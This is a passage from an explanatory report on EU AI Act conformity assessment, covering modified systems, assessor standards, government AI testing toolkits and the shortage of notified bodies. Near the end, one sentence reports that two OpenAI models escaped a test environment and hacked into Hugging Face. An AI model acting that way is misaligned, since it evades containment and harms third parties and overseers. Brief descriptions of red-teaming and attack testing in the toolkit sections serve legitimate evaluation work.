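Other changes would clearly fall outside the plan. If the company replaced the model's architecture, it would have to notify the assessor, who might well require a new assessment. If the company adapted the system to recognise regular customers for marketing, it would need a new assessment even if the model stayed the same, because the intended purpose would have changed. The definition also covers changes made by others, such as a club lowering the match threshold so that weaker resemblances set off an alarm. That could affect compliance, and the company would do well to specify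 the permitted range of settings in advance.

Monthly updates are harder to plan when the model comes from a supplier, because the software company cannot describe changes it does not know about. It could stay with the version it has tested until it has run its own tests on a newer one, as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

But "any new version that passes our tests" may be too vague to count as a planned change. If it does count, a provider could replace its whole model without a new assessment. Otherwise, the company might need 12 assessments a year, and at the speed of Spanish medical device approvals, the supplier would have released several newer versions before the first assessment was finished. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) emphasises how often AI systems change and notes that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification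 in June 2026. An answer to this question would be among the most useful things those guidelines could include.

### When is a changed system still the certified one?

These rules assume that someone can tell whether an updated system is still the one the assessor examined. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects this to philosophers' long debate about the identity of artefacts. The best-known puzzle is whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, one at a time.

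Ferrario gives the example of a certified system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, far more older patients arrive than the developers expected. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias and introduces a new type of explanation. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

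On Ferrario's account, an AI system remains the same over time if and only if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the same degree of success in meeting them (its "trustworthiness level"). Unless the provider had planned for them, the new constraints and explanations alter the emergency system's profile, so it fails this test. The Act would probably lead to a similar result, but it only defines when a changed system counts as new, while Ferrario's criterion also defines when it counts as the same.

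Applied strictly, the criterion is too demanding for the stadium system. Retraining nearly always changes an error rate slightly, so the company's system would count as new every month. Ferrario combines the different requirements into a single level, which could be coarse enough that small changes don't affect it. But a single level can also hide a trade-off, since a version that produced fewer false alarms overall but more among older women might score the same as its predecessor. Separate limits for each requirement, as in the monthly release test, avoid this problem. Ferrario presents the framework as a way of thinking about audits and does not claim to have tested it as a compliance procedure.

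Ferrario also considers whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system, and finds that the Act has no test for this outside product law. In his example, a vendor offers two airports face recognition systems that rely on the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Officials consider the two systems equivalent, and the vendor disagrees. Medical device law does have a concept of equivalence, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from one device for another if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar.

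The same uncertainty would arise if the software company installed its system at a second club with different cameras. It might be unclear whether the certificate covered that installation, or whether a fault at one club obliged the company to correct the system at both. The certificate must contain the information needed to identify the system, so the notified body can prevent much of this uncertainty by listing the software versions, camera types and range of settings it examined.

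### What each standard for assessors covers

The standards for assessment bodies have similar numbers but cover different work. ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to confuse with them, but it applies to the company being assessed.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluating a product and deciding whether to certify it |
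| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditing how an organisation runs its work |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Producing valid test results |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Additional requirements for auditing organisations that develop or use AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies and other organisations that develop or use AI | Managing AI and its risks within the organisation |

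According to CEN-CENELEC, a certifier working under 17065 can include laboratory tests under 17025 in its evaluation. For the stadium system, a laboratory could measure the error rates, and the certifier would weigh them with the documentation and the audit. Jacobs and colleagues, like the European accreditation bodies, prefer 17065 under Annex VII.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not establish competence to assess technical systems. Where product laws let a notified body approve a manufacturer's full quality system, accreditation bodies often prefer 17021-1, but they then add requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues consider the standard adequate with those additions. ISO/IEC 42006 likewise supplements 17021-1 for audits of AI management systems.

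### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a system works

UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI and LRQA, were close to completing the process, and 12 more organisations were applying. As part of the assessment, UKAS was observing the certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. This is a serious check on whether they can audit a company, but it does not require them to measure how well a particular face-matching system recognises faces.

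Suppose two companies that sell stadium systems both hold a 42001 certificate. Each has assigned responsibility for AI risks, tests its software before release, records the results and follows up complaints. One company's system flags one innocent visitor in a thousand, and the other's flags ten in a thousand. An auditor could find that both management systems meet the standard, because the second company may have measured its error rate correctly, recorded it and decided that clubs would accept it. A product assessor would have to compare each error rate with a requirement for the system itself.

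The certificate would not replace the first half of Annex VII either, because the notified body has to audit the company against Article 17 of the Act, whatever other certificates the company holds. The company could reuse many of the same records, but the notified body would still have to examine the software after approving the quality system.

A management certificate is still useful evidence about a company that updates its model every month. A product test describes the version the assessor received, while an audit can show whether the company tests each new version and holds back the bad ones. A club considering the stadium system should therefore check what each certificate names. A 42001 certificate names an organisation and the activities the auditors covered, while an Annex VII certificate has to identify the AI system.

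## What do free government testing toolkits do, and what do they leave out?

The provider of the hiring tool has to assess its own system, but Annex VI of the AI Act includes no tests for it to run. Free government toolkits can help. Some contain software that measures how a model behaves, while others are checklists or spreadsheets where a company records what it has done. The best-known ones come from outside the EU, and none has a formal role in EU conformity assessment.

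| Toolkit | Systems and risks it covers | Skill needed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Models that classify or predict from tables or images: fairness, explainability, robustness. Its checklist covers all AI | Data science for the tests, compliance work for the checklist | Checklist updated in May 2025 |
| Project Moonshot and Starter Kit (Singapore) | Applications built on language models: five risks, including false answers and data leaks | Some technical setup, plus subject experts to design tests | Starter Kit 1.0 published in January 2026 |
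| AI Safety Evaluation Environment (Japan) | Language model systems: ten aspects, from toxic output to data quality | Some technical setup, plus the ability to prepare test data | Task force planning improvements in April 2026 |
| Dioptra (US) | Machine-learning models, originally image classifiers: deliberate attacks | Software engineering and machine-learning security | Version 1.1.0, still in development |
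| Inspect (UK) | Language models and agents: capabilities and safeguards | Python programming | Frequent updates since 2024 |
| AI Risk Management Toolkit (UK) | Any public-sector AI project: nine categories of risk, but no test software | A team from several professions | Published in September 2026 |

### AI Verify's checklist

Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist on how a company works with software that tests the company's model. Two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, developed it. Singapore launched it in May 2022 and made its code public in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, whose leading members include IMDA, Google and Microsoft, now publishes it.

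AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out the checklist, which covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and accountability. For each principle, it lists outcomes to aim for, processes that should lead to them, and the evidence a company should hold. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that people affected by a system learn its purpose and limits. One process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company answers each check with "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable".

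The current framework has 106 checks, including 17 on safety and 6 on fairness. The software's documentation still gives the 2023 version's total of 85. The framework has since expanded to cover generative AI, so anyone comparing two companies' checklists needs to know which version each used.

A "Yes" means the company has documents showing that it follows a process. The hiring tool's provider could truthfully answer that it has a procedure for choosing fairness measures even if the tool ranks women too low.

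### AI Verify's technical tests

The software tests a model for three of the 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes these as black-box tests, meaning the software feeds data into the model and examines the output without looking at the model's inner workings. The company supplies the saved model file, a test dataset and the settings.

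For the fairness test, the company also supplies the correct answers and chooses which groups to compare. The software calculates how error rates differ between, say, men and women. But nobody knows how rejected job applicants would have performed, so the hiring tool's provider would need a substitute for the correct answers, such as recruiters' past decisions. A model that had learned the recruiters' biases could then get a good score.

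The explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. One of its methods uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the inputs. The robustness test distorts the data, for example by blurring an image, and measures how far accuracy falls. With tabular data, it adds enough noise to make the model change its answer, then reduces the noise as far as it can without changing the answer back.

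Running the tests takes some technical skill. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* describes two ways to run them, typed commands and a web portal, but the portal needs background services that someone has to set up first. The tests also suit some systems better than others. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes a toolkit that supports supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and that others can extend with plug-ins. The stadium company would probably have to write a plug-in, because its software compares pairs of photographs and the standard fairness tests are for models that predict a category or a number.

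### What an AI Verify report contains

A company using AI Verify starts by choosing which charts and results to include in its report, and this choice determines which tests and checks are necessary, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. Companies that want to follow the whole framework can use a template, and only an unmodified report that follows the whole framework counts as an official AI Verify report.

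AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the results for an invented company with a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company answered "Yes" to 32 of the 85 process checks, "No" to 29 and "Not applicable" to 24. The summary also states that all three technical tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished running them.

The model did badly. It was right 50% of the time on the original data, which is no better than tossing a coin if defaults and repayments are equally common, and 26% of the time on the distorted data. The summary describes the drop as large and suggests ways to make the model more robust. The technical annex gives the same two figures but says that performance on both datasets is "the same". This is probably a fault in the template, but it would mislead a buyer who read only the annex's conclusion.

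The robustness figure is also less informative than it seems. In the annex's example, the software changed an 86-year-old applicant with gender code 1 into one aged 0 with gender code 233,600.6. No lender would receive such an application, so the test reveals little about how the model handles realistic errors such as a mistyped income. The annex warns that the method was designed for images and is not well tested on tables, but the summary of the result omits this warning.

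The company chose to test fairness only by gender and found differences of at most 0.04 on the two measures it selected. The explainability chart shows that the model also uses applicants' age and race, but the report contains no fairness results for either. The advice next to the chart is to consider sharing the main factors with stakeholders. It does not mention that a lender might break the law by using race or gender at all.

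These problems show how much of the interpretation the toolkit leaves to the company. The report contains no overall pass or fail, and a difference between groups needs no further action if the company considers it acceptable. The case is fictional, so it doesn't show how real lenders' models perform.

At launch, Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information (2022) stated in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* that the pilot version "does not define ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risks or bias, or completely safe. The pilot's stated purpose was to check developers' claims about their own systems.

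### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Singapore has a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for applications built on large language models. The AI Verify Foundation launched it in May 2024. Moonshot sends an application a set of prompts and scores the answers. It also supports red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail. If the hiring tool used a language model to read CVs, Moonshot would suit it better than AI Verify's software.

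AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes a typical run. The user connects the application, selects a risk such as data disclosure, and chooses how many prompts to send. Another language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, judges the answers. The user gets a grade from A to E and a file with every prompt, answer and judgement. The user must decide what grade is good enough.

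IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) provides voluntary guidelines on what to test. It covers false or invented answers, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts that try to override an application's safeguards. A company identifies which of these risks matter, sets its own pass marks, runs the tests, and analyses the results. IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a customer enquiry service.

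The tests cover both the whole application and its parts. For instance, a chatbot that searches company documents might retrieve the wrong document but still give the right answer. Testing the search component separately could reveal this fault, which a test of the chatbot's answers would miss.

The kit describes two ways to test for bias in decisions. A tester can compare outcomes across groups, or change one attribute and see whether the decision changes. For the second test, the hiring tool's provider could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. But IMDA does not recommend any ready-made benchmark for this risk, because each use has its own definition of fairness and acceptable outcomes.

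This is a serious limitation for high-risk systems, many of which make or support decisions about people. The ready-made tests mostly cover general chatbot behaviour, such as toxic content, so the provider of a hiring tool has to build the most important test itself. The Starter Kit's own list has no benchmark for bias in decisions, although AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes it among the risks that Moonshot's core benchmarks cover. Several other benchmarks, including those on Singapore's law and general facts, were still in development in January 2026.

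IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults, but if an application fails on one prompt in a hundred, 50 randomly chosen prompts will miss the fault about 60% of the time (0.99^50), and 200 prompts will miss it about 13% of the time.

The kit underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect very rare faults. It gives a figure of roughly 10,000 for detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 random prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000. A company that relied on the kit's figure would greatly overestimate what its test had ruled out. The kit also recommends red teaming for rare failures, which makes more sense than sending that many random prompts.

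Using a language model as the judge saves time, but the model can share the tested system's weaknesses, give different answers on different runs, or score responses higher for being longer. IMDA advises having human experts check a sample. Participants in Singapore's assurance pilot also found human experts critical at every stage of testing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

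### Japan's AI Safety Evaluation Environment

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body, released an open-source tool in September 2025. It tests language model systems against ten aims, including control of toxic output, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. The next month, the institute set up a task force with companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft. Members of the task force tried the tool and reported its faults.

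Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (April 2026) found that the tool lacked ready-made test data for different uses and that companies had no clear thresholds for deciding whether a result was acceptable. The task force also wanted faster processing, better ways to test long conversations, and several AI judges instead of one. It saw a need to repeat evaluations whenever the underlying model changes and to keep test data from leaking into developers' training data.

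The first two problems closely resemble Singapore's. Both governments can distribute software that runs a test, but find it much harder to provide suitable test data and a pass mark for every use. Programming alone won't solve this, because someone who knows hiring or medicine has to decide what a good result looks like.

One expert told the task force that companies should be able to use test results as evidence that they took reasonable care. This would give companies a better reason to use the tool, but also a reason to choose tests they expect to pass. The institute and the task force plan to draw up a roadmap for improving the tool.

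### Dioptra and Inspect

Dioptra, a testbed from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a narrower purpose. It measures how well machine-learning models withstand attacks and how much defences help (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*). Users can swap models, datasets, attacks and defences to see which combinations fail.

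The attacks are of three kinds: altering an input so that the model misclassifies it, corrupting the model's training data, and querying the model repeatedly to extract information. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, NIST originally built Dioptra for image classifiers, but users can adapt it to other models, such as speech recognition models. The stadium company might use it to test whether a banned visitor could avoid recognition by wearing specially patterned glasses. But Dioptra would not measure how often the system misidentifies ordinary visitors, which NIST examines separately in blind tests of face recognition software.

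Dioptra has a web interface, but NIST's *Dioptra Overview* tells users to build and start a set of Docker containers, packages that hold software and everything it needs to run. Most compliance officers would find this difficult, though it is routine for a software engineer. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, version 1.1.0 is the current release and development continues.

Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in May 2024, is a Python framework for testing language models. A user combines a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect can also test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks, and it comes with many ready-made tests of knowledge, coding, cybersecurity skills and safeguards. It works well for researchers who want to compare models. The hiring tool's provider could use it too, but would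 have to write its own test of how the tool treats applicants.

### The UK's toolkit for public-sector AI

The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* on 8 September 2026 for teams that build, buy or run AI in the public sector. It consists of guidance, a long list of questions, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard that summarises them. It contains no test software. The questions cover nine areas, including finance, law, fairness, security, and people's ability to contest a decision.

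A team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose a city council uses the face-matching software in its own stadium. It might score false alarms at 5 for likelihood, because they happen at every game, and 2 for impact, for a total of 10. A catastrophic failure with a 4% chance would total only 5, because it would score 5 for impact but 1 for likelihood, as does any risk with a probability below 5%. A near-certain nuisance with negligible impact would also total 5. Teams can weight the scores, and they should not rank risks by the product alone.

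Using the toolkit takes little programming but many kinds of expertise. The recommended team includes data specialists, engineers, security staff, lawyers, end users and experts in the relevant service. A small council may struggle to assemble such a team.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) criticises the guidance for recommending tests by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they must be. Either a colleague outside the team or an outside laboratory could meet that description.

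### A self-assessment of an emotion recognition system

There is little published evidence of what happens when developers take a real system through a free assessment tool from start to finish. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) is an exception. It uses a free catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue resembles AI Verify's checklist more than its software, because assessors work through detailed questions and take the measurements themselves.

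The system belonged to an art installation called RIOT, in which a webcam records a viewer's face and a film changes according to the emotion the software detects. The original software was no longer in active development, so Autischer and colleagues rebuilt it as a baseline. They tested it, corrected the faults they found, and assessed the new version against the catalogue. They covered only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, because they lacked time for the others.

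| Measure | Rebuilt baseline | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in its predictions | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.6% |

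The baseline's documented accuracy did not show that its confidence was barely above 25%, the level it would have had if it assigned equal probability to all four emotions. The original datasets also had no information on people's sex, race or age, so nobody could have checked fairness. Autischer and colleagues used software to estimate these characteristics, added a third dataset and trained a larger model. They also simulated poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

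The exercise clearly led to a better-documented system, and probably to a more accurate one. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because the two accuracy figures come from different data. Autischer and colleagues count the rise in the model's confidence to 78.7% as a gain in reliability, but the new model was right only 68.2% of the time. If both figures are averages over the same images, the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

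The assessors' verdict on fairness is too generous. They set a minimum accuracy of 60% and concluded that the differences between groups were acceptable, although the system reached only 45.6% for people aged 70 or over. They explain that they could not find more training data, that older people are not the installation's main audience, and that other uses would require fixing the problem. This may be reasonable for an art project, but it shows that an assessor who built the system can find a fault, report it honestly and still pass the system.

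Autischer and colleagues give two reasons why their work does not establish legal conformity. The harmonised European standards were incomplete, so following the catalogue could not give the system a presumption of conformity. The catalogue is also not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the legal procedure that ends in an EU declaration of conformity. The second reason will still apply after the standards are finished. Like the stadium company, a provider selling such a system without those standards would need a notified body, however thorough its own assessment.

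### What toolkits do well

The strongest argument for toolkits is that a company can use them early, when it is still cheap to fix faults that might lead a notified body to reject its application. Autischer and colleagues also found that working through the catalogue during development produced much of the documentation.

Toolkits also make tests easier to repeat. The stadium company could run the same tests on every monthly version of its model and see whether errors had increased. An outsider with the same model, data and settings could check the result, which is hard when a company reports a figure from its own private software. But the company can run a test many times and publish only the best result.

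The software is free, but users still have to pay for staff time and may have to pay each time they use a language model as a judge. A common format also helps buyers. If two hiring tools come with AI Verify reports, an employer can find the fairness results under the same heading in both. However, each provider chooses its own data and measures, and the employer can compare the figures only if the data are similar and the measures are the same.

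### What toolkits cannot check

AI Verify's sample report gives the names of the model file and the test dataset, but it doesn't prove that the provider sells that version of the model. A provider could test one version in March and ship another in April, by mistake or on purpose. The toolkit can't detect the switch because it only processes the file it receives, but a notified body can compare the tested version with the one on sale.

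A toolkit also cannot check whether the test data fit the intended use. It would not detect that the stadium company had uploaded only well-lit portraits, or that a provider had tested its hiring tool on applications for office jobs and sold it to a hospital.

AI Verify's checklist covers how a company works, but the company fills it in itself. Without an outside audit, 106 "Yes" answers don't show that the answers are true.

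No toolkit can issue the certificate that a biometric system may need. The hiring tool needs no certificate, but a toolkit's results can serve as evidence in its technical documentation.

### Were toolkits meant to do more?

Defenders of the toolkits reply that these criticisms are misplaced because governments built the toolkits for self-testing. The 2022 announcement supports this defense, since it describes a toolkit for "convenient self-assessment" and states its limits plainly. It would be unfair to blame a free program for failing to audit the company that runs it.

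This is a good defence of the software, but a weaker one of its sponsors' claims about it. In the same announcement, the sponsors promised that companies could demonstrate responsible AI in an "objective and verifiable manner", but a self-test can't do that when the company picks the data and the measures. The AI Verify Foundation also says in its FAQ that the toolkit was primarily an audit and testing tool, meant for independent third parties as well as for self-assessment.

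That wider purpose suggests that AI Verify could be better used by an outside tester, who would obtain the version of the AI system on sale, choose the test data and run the software. The calculations would be the same, but the provider would no longer control what went into them. Singapore seems to be moving in this direction, as the AI Verify Foundation now accredits firms that test AI systems for others. An employer that receives an AI Verify report should therefore ask who ran the tests and who chose the data.

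## Are there enough qualified people to assess these systems?

The stadium company needs a notified body designated for remote biometric identification and may struggle to find one. Nannini and colleagues found that no member state had formally designated a notified body under the AI Act by early 2026. Evidence from the rest of the year suggests the number is still very small. The company can check the European Commission's public list of notified bodies, which the Commission must keep up to date, according to its *Article 35* page.

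The EU doesn't need a huge number of assessors. For biometrics alone, a few dozen working full-time might be enough. But assessors need an unusual mix of skills, and they must work for an organisation that has completed a slow approval process.

### Why designation is taking so long

An assessment body cannot apply until its member state has a notifying authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 28* page. Many states were late to appoint one. On 17 June 2026, the identity of the national authorities was clear in only 9 of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026), an information website on the Act. Austria, for example, had opened an AI help desk but had not yet appointed its notifying or market surveillance authorities.

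The first step can take a long time. The EU rules on designating assessment bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but Germany's implementing law only came into force on 29 July 2026, according to the country's network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Under the government's bill, as described in *EU AI Act Implementation*, the regulator shares the role of notifying authority with the authorities that already handle product laws, and the national accreditation body, DAkkS, assesses and monitors the applicants.

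Some certifiers already have accreditation. DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced on 10 March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation for the same three types of system.

DEKRA described itself as "now authorized" to assess these systems, which overstates its status if it holds only an accreditation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page states that only notified bodies may carry out conformity assessments under the Act. Neither company mentioned a notification in its announcement. Still, both have completed an important step, and the stadium company could reasonably contact them first.

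Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in 2026 that even if legislators acted swiftly, designation procedures might not begin until early 2027 because they must wait for implementing acts at EU and national level. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical AI that needs a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB also expects late standards to make each assessment more complex. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, had already reported the association's concern that a shortage of assessors could hinder the AI Act.

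Team-NB's members would have to go through designation themselves, so they would benefit from a lighter procedure or a later deadline. But the European Union also cites the late national frameworks, in the preamble to the 2026 amendment, as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. The amendment's transitional arrangement for bodies that already assess products helps makers of medical AI, but there is no equivalent for biometrics.

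Suppose a notifying authority opened its first designation procedure in January 2027 and took six months to complete it. The stadium company could then apply to the new notified body in July, five months before the rules start. The medical device approvals that AESIA described took 6 to 12 months on average, so even a six-month assessment would end in January 2028, a month after the rules start. An accredited certifier might get through designation faster, but the company would still have little time to correct any faults the assessor found.

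### What one assessment requires

| Skill | What the assessor might have to find out about the stadium system |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Could retraining on one club's photographs make the software worse at another club? |
| Statistics | Did the company test enough people to support its claimed error rate? |
| Security | Could an outsider add a face to the list of banned visitors? |
| Knowledge of the sector | What do stewards do when an alarm goes off in a crowded entrance? |
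| Law | Did the company meet the conditions for using data on ethnicity to check for bias? |
| Auditing | Do staff follow the release procedure, or did they only write it down? |

An assessor who lacks one of these skills can miss a serious problem. Suppose the company tested its system on 1,000 innocent visitors and had no false alarms. A system that wrongly flags 3 visitors in a thousand would still produce that result about 5% of the time (0.997^1000), and it would set off about 120 false alarms in a crowd of 40,000. A statistician would ask for a larger test, but a lawyer or a quality auditor could easily accept this one.

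Few people have all six skills, so a notified body will usually need a team. It also can't assume that an expert in one type of AI can assess another. The EU's new designation codes list images and video, text, sound, structured data and generative AI as separate fields, and put AI agents under emerging technologies.

The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science, studied which skills AI auditors need. They found that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, regulatory and ethical compliance, and the relevant sector. Governance auditors also need skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex AI systems. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society.

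Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses offer little practical help and the relevant ones are expensive. There is no clear route into the job. Courses in data science, cybersecurity and internal auditing each cover part of the work, and the occupational standards that include the necessary skills don't explain how to combine them. A firm that wants to expand therefore needs its experienced staff to train new hires, which leaves them less time for assessments.

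### What the UK's figures count

The UK government estimates that 524 companies operated in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, and that the sector employs about 12,500 people, or about 24 per company. It also estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms", but does not describe all of them as specialists or explain how they relate to the 524.

None of these figures counts qualified assessors. The market includes companies that sell software tools as well as companies that carry out audits, and the government describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of it. Some of the 12,500 could certainly help assess a face recognition system, but the total doesn't show how many. Firms, especially small ones, have told the government that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills.

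The government also believes the market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. If each worker continued to add the same value, this would require more than 230,000 people. Such growth seems unlikely without much higher productivity, probably through AI, or a large shift towards selling software.

### Why the UK is building a profession first

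The UK considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying firms' procedures, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with individuals because it considered the market too immature for the other two. Standards for accrediting assurance firms are still few and narrow. Certifying a procedure such as a bias audit might suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and it would make the method harder to improve.

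The government also decided against setting up a regulated profession immediately. Instead, it planned a consortium of professional bodies and organisations from the UK's quality system. The consortium started in June 2026 and is to spend its first year laying the groundwork for a profession, including a voluntary code of ethics. It is also to help draw up a skills framework and map the information assessors need from their clients. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, possibly starting with auditors.

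This order makes sense, since nobody can examine auditors fairly before agreeing on what they should know. But a qualified auditor can work for a firm that gives her too little time or pressures her to approve a client's system. Accrediting firms is meant to address these problems, which certifying individuals does not solve.

The EU must approve organisations before they can carry out legally required assessments. UK assurance firms can work now, but their customers have little independent evidence of how good the firms are. The UK can wait to approve firms because it has no general legal requirement for outside AI assessment comparable to the one the stadium company faces in the EU.

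### The medical device precedent

The EU has already had a severe shortage of notified bodies for medical devices. The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, required existing bodies to qualify again under stricter rules. In January 2023, when the European Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time, it reported that 36 bodies had qualified. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, or about one for every four applications. More than 21,000 certificates issued under the older rules were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024.

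Legislators postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones. The number of notified bodies rose to about 50 by 2025, but delays continued, as the 18-month waits in Spain show. The European Commission continued to track applications and certificates through its *Notified bodies survey on certifications and applications* (2024). A similar survey for AI, started as soon as the first body is designated, would reveal a backlog before it became severe.

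The timing is the part of this experience most likely to be repeated. If designation takes up most of the transition period, every provider will have to apply in the time left. Providers may also put off applying in the hope of an extension like the one given in 2023 to manufacturers who were not ready.

The same organisations may face both queues. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes BSI's Dutch company and two DEKRA companies, one of them Dutch. BSI and DEKRA could therefore need experts in face recognition for the December 2027 deadline and in medical imaging for August 2028. Some machine-learning specialists could do both, which is useful for the companies but means that one queue can lengthen the other.

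However, the AI queue should be shorter. The medical device crisis came largely from thousands of existing products that needed new certificates by a fixed date. The AI Act largely exempts systems already on the market, and most of the listed uses don't need a notified body. But AI systems change more often than most medical devices, so assessors may spend more of their time reassessing products they have already certified.

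### How many assessors would it take?

The number of full-time assessors needed is the number of assessments per year, multiplied by the person-days each takes, divided by the days an assessor works per year. As an illustration, if 1,000 systems need an assessment in one year, each assessment takes 40 person-days, and an assessor works 200 days, the work requires 1,000 × 40 / 200 = 200 assessors. That is 1.6% of the people in the UK's assurance sector.

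The answer depends heavily on how much work each assessment takes and how many systems the law covers.

| Assumption | Outside assessments per year | Person-days each | Full-time assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Only 10% of the systems need an outside body | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| One assessor works full-time for 6 months on each | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| One assessor works full-time for 12 months on each | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
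| One assessor works full-time for 18 months on each | 1,000 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 12 months of full-time work, and only 10% need an outside body | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The periods of 6, 12 and 18 months match AESIA's figures for medical devices. The UK government gives a similar average of six months to a year for certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of IT products. But these figures measure how long applicants wait, and an assessor spends much of that time on other cases or waiting for documents. If an assessment takes 40 person-days spread over 18 months, it occupies about 13% of one person's working time. The figures in the rows that assume full-time work are therefore probably far too high.

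The share of systems that require outside assessment is mainly a legal choice. Once the standards are complete and many biometric providers can assess their own systems, the number of assessors needed in this example could fall below 20. If the Commission instead extended outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses, the number would return to 200.

The work also accumulates. If notified bodies certified 1,000 new systems every year, they would have 4,000 under surveillance after four years. Spending five person-days a year on each would require another 100 assessors, not counting renewals or reassessments after major changes.

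There may also be enough assessors overall but too few with a particular skill. Suppose 8 of the 40 days require a specialist in face recognition, and the notified bodies employ ten such specialists in total. If each works 200 days a year, they can complete 10 × 200 / 8, or 250, assessments a year, however many lawyers and auditors the bodies hire. A shortage of specialists is a more likely obstacle than a shortage of people overall, and it gives notified bodies a reason to share specialists or bring them in from universities.

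### Public bodies need the same experts

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If all of them did nothing but 40-day assessments, they could complete 180 a year. But the AI Office also has to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and it gained new powers to do so in August 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Incidents like this could easily take up the unit's time.

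The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but it guarantees no particular sum, and the funding is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continuing criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. More staff at the AI Office would not directly shorten the stadium company's wait, since notified bodies carry out the assessments.

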